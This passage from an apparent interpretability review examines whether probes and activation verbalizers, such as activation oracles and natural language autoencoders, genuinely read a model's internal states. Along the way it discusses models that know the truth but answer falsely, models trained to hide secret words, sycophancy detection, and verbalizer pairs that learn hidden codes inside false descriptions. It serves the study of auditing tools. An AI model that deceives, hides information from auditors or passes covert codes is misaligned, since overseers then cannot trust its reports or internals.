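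*Cosine Misleads* (2026) found a closer connection in vision-language models that compute intermediate vectors before answering. Across the variants it tested, models whose answers were easier to decode just before output also depended more on the intermediate vectors. The correlation between probe accuracy and the response to damage was −0.92 when the experimenters cut the vectors short and −0.98 when they added a little noise. But the probe and the damage were at different places in the model, so the correlation does not show that a vector affects the output whenever a probe can decode the answer from it.

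### Four combinations

A property can be used or unused by the network, and a reader can extract the answer or infer it. All four combinations are possible:

| | The reader extracts the answer | The reader infers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The network uses the property** | A layer stores a conclusion, and both the reader and the later layers read it | A layer stores only the inputs, and both the reader and the later layers work out the conclusion |
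| **The network does not use the property** | A layer stores a conclusion that no later layer reads | A layer stores inputs that the later layers ignore, and the reader works out the conclusion |

The exclusive-or example with the stored $z$ belongs in the top left when the reader returns $z$. Marks and Tegmark describe a similar case in a trained model. They could apply the model's output step directly to some activations from late in its computation and get words like "true". A probe on those activations can return the answer the model is about to give, and the model uses that answer.

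The bottom left includes the network from the section on swap tests, which adds two numbers in a hidden unit whose output weight is zero. The count in the last object patches is probably an example from a trained network.

The earlier layer that stores only two bits is an example of the top right. The later layers and a linear probe both work out from the sum whether both bits are 1. If all four inputs are equally common, the average activation is (½, ½). Reflecting along the probe's direction swaps (1, 1) and (0, 0) and leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same, so the network's answer and the probe's answer change on exactly the same inputs. The edit can't be dismissed as unnatural, because every edited state also occurs on a real input. Yet the layer never stored whether both bits are 1, and the probe inferred it.

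If the later layers ignored both bits, the same probe would belong in the bottom right. It would still be correct every time, but reflection would not change the network's output. Jin and Rinard's probes for the robot's state under the adversarial rules come close to this case, because the network's task did not require it to compute those states.

At best, a test of behaviour can identify the correct row of this table, but not the correct column. It can also get the row wrong, because a probe that infers its answer has to read the information it infers from, and the network may use that information for something else. For example, a probe for random word tags has to identify each word, so editing the representation along the probe's direction could disturb the network's predictions even though the network never uses the tags.

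### A model that knows the truth and gives another answer

The effect of an edit would depend on the kind of error Bob makes. In the task that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". The model doesn't need the right answer to answer as Bob, even if it has worked it out. But in the addition task, the model presumably needs the true sum to recognise Bob's answer, which is that sum with its first digit raised by one.

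Suppose a model stores the truth and a separate wrong answer, and gives the truth for Alice and the wrong answer for Bob. A later layer stores whichever answer it is about to give. Two probes trained on Alice's prompts would then behave as follows:

| What the probe reads | Correct for Alice | Correct for Bob's errors | Editing it changes Alice's answer | Editing it changes Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
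| The truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The answer about to be given | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If we require an effect on Bob's answer, we reject the truth probe and keep the one that repeats the error. Requiring a probe to extract something the model computed does not solve this problem either, because both probes do that.

A model could also use the truth to choose a convincing falsehood. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive as well as one that is trying to be honest, but the two will behave very differently. Editing the representation of truth might then change a deceptive model's output in the opposite direction from an honest model's, so we cannot predict the effect unless we know what the model is trying to do.

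*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines a gap between a model's activations and its answers without finetuning the model to make errors. It compares a linear probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer in the same run, on questions about which of two events causes the other. The activations can encode the direction of causation even when the answer does not express it.

Supporters of the use requirement can reply that the truth only has to affect behaviour on some task. Harding defines use relative to a task, so the truth could count as used when the model answers as Alice but not when it answers as Bob. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation depend on a task makes the account less general. This matters here because we would train and test the probe where the model is honest and then rely on it where the model is not. The good results on Bob's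 prompts support relying on it this way for the quirky models, but not for every model.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which a model always follows some process other than tracking the truth, and the two differ only on questions people cannot check. There would then be no equivalent of Alice's prompts. Every checkable answer would be correct, and an edit could change those answers without affecting any representation of the truth.

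### Recording the probe and several behaviours

A more informative experiment would edit what appears to be the network's stored conclusion, then record the probe's answer and several behaviours that might depend on that conclusion. The experimenter should not use the probe's weights to choose the edit, because that would determine the effect on a linear probe's score in advance.

One of the quirky tasks asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and Bob answers yes if the city is east of the prime meridian. Suppose the model stores Sydney's latitude and longitude and has also concluded that the city is in the south. It uses longitude to answer as Bob, but uses its conclusion about the hemisphere when asked which months are warm there. We could change the conclusion and the latitude separately:

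| What we record | Change only the conclusion to "north" | Change only the latitude to a northern one |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's answer about the hemisphere | Still yes | Still yes |
| Answer about the warm months | Changes | Stays the same |
| Probe that reads the conclusion | Changes to north | Still south |
| Probe that works from latitude | Still south | Changes to north |

The question about warm months shows that the model uses the conclusion, though Bob's answer alone would suggest that the conclusion has no effect. The probes' answers show which probe reads it. The second edit helps confirm the result, since a probe whose answer doesn't change after the first edit might be reading another copy of the conclusion.

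The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues comes closest to this design because it records how both the probe and the model respond to the same edit. But it measures only one behaviour, and it removes features without establishing whether they represent a conclusion or the information used to reach it.

If the probe's answer changes but none of the recorded behaviours do, the probe may still be reading a real conclusion that the model uses for something else or does not use at all. Recording more behaviours makes the first explanation less likely but cannot rule out the second. Rejecting the probe then would mean rejecting it for reading knowledge the model does not act on.

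## Whether language models that describe activations read them or answer from the text

A verbalizer is often a copy of the target network, so if it can recover the input text from the activations, it can usually answer without using anything the target has computed. Its answers convey privileged information only if they contain something nobody could get from the target's input or by querying the target.

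*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examines two methods. In Patchscopes, which requires no training, the experimenter copies one token's activation into a language model (the verbalizer) while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and records how it continues. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, and inserts the activations of all the tokens instead of just one.

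### Text without activations

Earlier researchers had evaluated both methods on simple facts. For example, the input might mention the United States, and the question would ask for its currency. In the paper's test, an ordinary copy of the same model received the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Target and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
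|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline shows that a good score on these questions is no evidence of privileged information. It can't show how LIT arrives at its answers, because it doesn't intervene on the target or the verbalizer.

LIT and the text-only model had equal averages for Llama, but each did better on some tasks. LIT did better on which sport an athlete plays (0.84 vs 0.76), and the text-only model did better on which country a food comes from (0.58 vs 0.45). LIT's lead on sports may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LIT is trained to give short answers, while an ordinary chat model may still be introducing its answer at that point.

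A verbalizer would first have to recover the text, which is possible in principle according to the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. To test whether a trained model can do this well enough, the team trained a Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. This two-step method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question, and both averaged 0.64. With only one token's activation, the reconstructions were worse, and the answers were about as good as Patchscopes' on half of the tasks.

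This inversion test is also a baseline. It shows that the activations contain enough of the text to support the answers, but LIT may get its answers another way. In one setting, LIT failed to use the text. Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, had an accuracy between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six tasks, although it does well on the same questions when it can see the text.

### Facts that only one model has learned

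The paper's third test intervenes on the models' training data rather than on the activations. Like Jin and Rinard's altered program meanings, it changes which answers the target could have learned. The team created PersonaQA, a set of invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They trained a target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then had a verbalizer that had not been trained on these texts answer questions about the people from the target's activations.

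In the basic version, a person's name is a clue to the other facts. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but a text-only model that had never encountered these people was right 36% of the time. Shuffling the facts among the people removes this clue, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When the verbalizer read a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and facts, LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0.00 on every question.

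These zeros would count strongly against the verbalizer if the activations clearly contained the answers. The team confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but a network may retrieve a fact only when prompted for it, so the activations for a person's name may not contain it. To check, they created a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per question, and trained a linear probe on the activations for 160 of them. On the other 40, its accuracy was between 0.18 and 0.38, depending on the question. Guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so the activations seem to contain the information, but only weakly. A verbalizer would also have difficulty naming a made-up food it had never encountered.

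The team then taught the verbalizer the facts too. Finally, they paired this verbalizer with a target that had not learned the facts. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six questions. The first row comes from the smaller set of people.

| Who has learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.15–0.33 | 0.18–0.47 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.12–0.45 | 0.24–0.50 |

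The last row is the paper's strongest evidence of reader-side inference. This target stores no facts about the people, so a verbalizer that relied on the target's stored facts could be right only by luck. LIT averaged 0.27 over the six questions, compared with 0.24 when both models stored the facts. The verbalizer apparently recovered the name from the activations and supplied the facts itself. Luck could explain the 0.12 for countries, but it would explain the 0.45 for foods only if one food was much more common than the others.

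### What Activation Oracles recover

LIT's training data covered a narrow range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers, which they call oracles, on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the position the oracle reads. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target model. They then tested the oracles on versions of the target with new knowledge or behaviour, without training them on any of those versions.

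In one test, which used a new version of PersonaQA with shuffled facts, the target model received only the words "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for three openly available models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The text contains only a name and the oracle never learned about these people, so it could not answer correctly from the text or its own knowledge except by chance. This is good evidence that verbalizers can convey some privileged information.

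The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode this knowledge robustly.

Another test used 20 models that play a game like Taboo. Each has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word from the activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Again, the oracle had never been given any of the secret words.

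Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, had less success with the oracles on other tasks. They point out that about 600,000 of the training examples reward the oracle for predicting nearby words, so it is heavily trained to recover text. In their cleanest test, the target solved problems that were either complete or missing necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They collected 54 short fragments of its reasoning that occur in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle read the activations over these fragments and had to decide whether information was missing.

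The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems. It seems to respond to the words rather than to the target's state. But the test is valid only if the activations over such a short fragment record whether the problem was complete. They may not, because the target might attend back to the problem only when that information is needed. A probe that succeeded on the same activations would have made the oracle's failure much more informative.

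In another experiment, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after Jakkli and colleagues removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text. They then changed an earlier step in the reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but did not change the words that the oracle read. Every time the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword that came just before those words. For example, its answer changed from algebraic identities to checking the last digit, but "units digit" was already in the preceding text.

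### Better training and learned blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data to make text recovery less useful. A language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part. Together with other changes, such as reading several layers at once, this raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

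They also argue that Jakkli and colleagues underestimated the original oracles because these tend to answer "no" to every question. On a task about whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it generally assigned "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user than when it wasn't, and ranking the examples by this probability gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

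These results show that the oracles are more useful than they first appeared, but they do not fully rule out that the oracles answer from recovered text. The oracle is a copy of the target, so if it recovers the first part of the reasoning, it may be able to predict what the target would do next. A question that is hard for someone reading the text may therefore be easier for the oracle. Bauer and colleagues describe their tests as attempting to be robust to text recovery, and say that the new oracles still frequently make things up.

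Repeated sampling can remove many of the errors. On the Taboo task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is useful here because the secrets are known and the error rate can be checked, but it would not reveal whether a verbalizer was consistently answering from its own knowledge.

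Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle gets worse when it trains on the model it has to read. They trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. The table shows how often different oracles named the secret word of models that give hints and were trained only on the game.

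| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% | 99% |
| On a model hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| On a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot is specific to the word. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A likely reason is that the hidden word left a trace in every training example, whatever the question was. A model can learn during training to ignore a trace that never helps distinguish one answer from another.

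The information was still present, since an oracle trained on the original model could name the hidden word from the same activations, and a linear probe could identify it inside the oracle that failed to report it. The probe result is weaker evidence, because each hidden word goes with particular fine-tuned models, so the probe may be detecting the model rather than the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the failing oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability it gave the hidden word rose again, so part of the failure comes from what those layers had learned. A verbalizer's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the target model does not represent it.

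### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders need no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and turns it back into an activation $\hat h$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two, and the quality of the result is the fraction of variance explained:

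$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing $\bar h$ gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Descriptions stay readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to those summaries. But the two copies could still end up using a false sentence as a code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn that this sentence goes with Joseon passages and rebuild their activations well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural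 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct.

The Claude autoencoders make many false claims about their input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and false claims were usually related to the text. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably check individual claims.

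They also tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the autoencoders do not seem to rely on particular wording. However, these tests would not detect a code like the one about King Jungjong, because the French translation would still contain the false claim.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The test replaces one claim in a description $z$ with a false alternative, giving $z'$, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

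$$\Delta = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z')$$

The score $\tilde r$ is 0 for a reconstruction no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 for a perfect match. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims changed the score by more than 0.05. The 2% is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Still, most of the score evidently comes from the general subject. Linear probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the subject, which suggests that the activation often lacked the details the verbalizer supplied.

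Dingeto then trained small autoencoders on artificial stories, where the truth of every claim is known. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Some false statements mattered a great deal to the reconstruction because the reconstructor had learned what the verbalizer used them for. To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. Where there had been codes, the share of claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. This tests for codes more directly than paraphrasing does, though nobody knows how common they are in autoencoders for large models.

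An autoencoder's descriptions may also leave out what an auditor most wants to know, such as whether pressure changed a model's answer. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, asked two models the same survey questions with and without pressure to choose a particular answer, such as a user's stated preference. The autoencoders described the activation at the end of the prompt. A simple classifier using the words in these descriptions predicted the model's upcoming answer almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98. On whether the pressure had changed the answer, it scored between 0.577 and 0.601, where 0.5 is chance.

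A linear probe on the same activations did better at this, by 0.06 to 0.28 across Sood's comparisons, so the activations contained some of the information. Sood also added a sentence to each description that stated, correctly or incorrectly, whether the pressure had worked. The correct sentence did not help the reconstructor more than the incorrect one, so training had not rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning whether the pressure had worked.

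The verbalizer identified the model's answer almost perfectly at a point where the model had not yet written it, so the description contained something not stated in the prompt. But the verbalizer is a copy of the model, so it could have recovered the prompt and predicted the answer from that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also offer causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model then chose odd numbers more often.

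These edits show that the reconstructor can turn a description into an effective change to the activations. They are weaker evidence that the original description was right. The experimenters supplied the word "mouse", and adding a direction that favours "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the verbalizer had guessed "rabbit" from the text. Šekrst and Geld similarly object that, in the experiment with rewards, the model may respond to the edit as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised, whatever the original state represented.

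Some researchers prefer tests that check an explanation without depending on it. In one example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing an internal feature for Texas with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as expected if the model first works out the state.

### Planting a concept

Another way to avoid relying on the text is to put something into the activations and find out whether the reader reports it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, which had to report on their own activations without a separate verbalizer. To get a vector for a word $w$, Lindsey recorded the activation $h(w)$ at the end of the prompt "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average for other words:

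$$v_w = h(w) - \operatorname{mean}_{w'} h(w')$$

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added $v_w$ to the activations while the model read the question and answered it. The text was the same in every trial, so a model that relied only on the text could not tell whether a thought had been injected.

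Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models reported one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably low but may not be zero.

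To count as a success, the model had to notice the injection before it had mentioned the concept. Otherwise it could have found out by reading its own answer. Lindsey also checked for less interesting explanations:

- The injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. But it did not produce more positive answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no.
- The model might claim to have detected something because this gives it an excuse to talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.
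- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors had to be much larger before the model noticed anything, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

The result is much weaker when the prompt does not tell the model to expect an injection. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

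Concept injection has a clear advantage over most tests of verbalizers because the experimenter plants the right answer and so knows what it is. It shows that these models' reports can depend on their internal states. But a planted vector is a much simpler target than a conclusion the model reaches on its own, and injecting it may create a state that no ordinary input produces. The models also succeeded only 20% of the time, even with this simpler target.

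Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for pirates to a model's activations and asked an oracle whether the model was behaving strangely. At a low strength, the model's text barely changed. The oracle detected a change, but a separate language model that read only the text did not. The test covered only one concept and one model, but it shows that an oracle that failed other tests could still respond to something beyond the text.

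### One text, several networks

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* ends by proposing a test with inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be reporting what the target has learned. A stronger version gives the same text to two targets that have learned different things and has the same verbalizer read both. The verbalizer's answers should change to match each target if it reports what that target has learned, but stay the same if it recovers the text or relies on what it learned itself. The Alignment Research Center similarly expected an honest reporter to depend on its particular predictor.

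Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, carried out this test with the Taboo game. They made three versions of each of four language models, one hiding the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The autoencoders' verbalizers came from the original models and received no further training. All three versions of a model got the same prompts, which asked for the secret word but contained none of the three words.

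The descriptions named the right secret at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, and a secret belonging to one of the other versions at no more than 2.8%. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same, only the activations can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that a verbalizer's output can contain information that comes from neither the text nor the verbalizer's own training.

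The comparison with other versions is necessary because a verbalizer may produce a word often, whatever activations it is given. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar check on models trained to hide various words. Mentions of the wrong word were usually rare, but for Qwen 2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models trained to hide other words. Without the check, the verbalizer would have seemed very good at reading the model that hides "book".

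A verbalizer may fail the test because it answers from the text, because the target does not represent the fact at the positions the verbalizer reads, or because the verbalizer has a blind spot like the ones Bersia and Gaintseva found. A second reader, such as a probe trained on other examples, can help distinguish these explanations.

Passing the test rules out answers from the text alone, but the verbalizer may still infer part of its answer. A model that hides the word "moon" might have activations that represent the night sky and tides, because it is preparing hints about them, and the verbalizer could work out the word from these. The secret would then affect the verbalizer's answer, as it should, but the verbalizer would have inferred the word rather than read it.

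To test for this, the two targets would need to share the facts that the answer follows from and differ only in the conclusion they draw. Suppose we teach both that an invented person, Mira, lives in Lyon, and teach only the second that Lyon is in Italy. We then give both the sentence "My name is Mira" and ask the verbalizer which country she lives in. A verbalizer that finds only the city will answer "France" for both. If it answers "Italy" for the second target, it has found more than the city.
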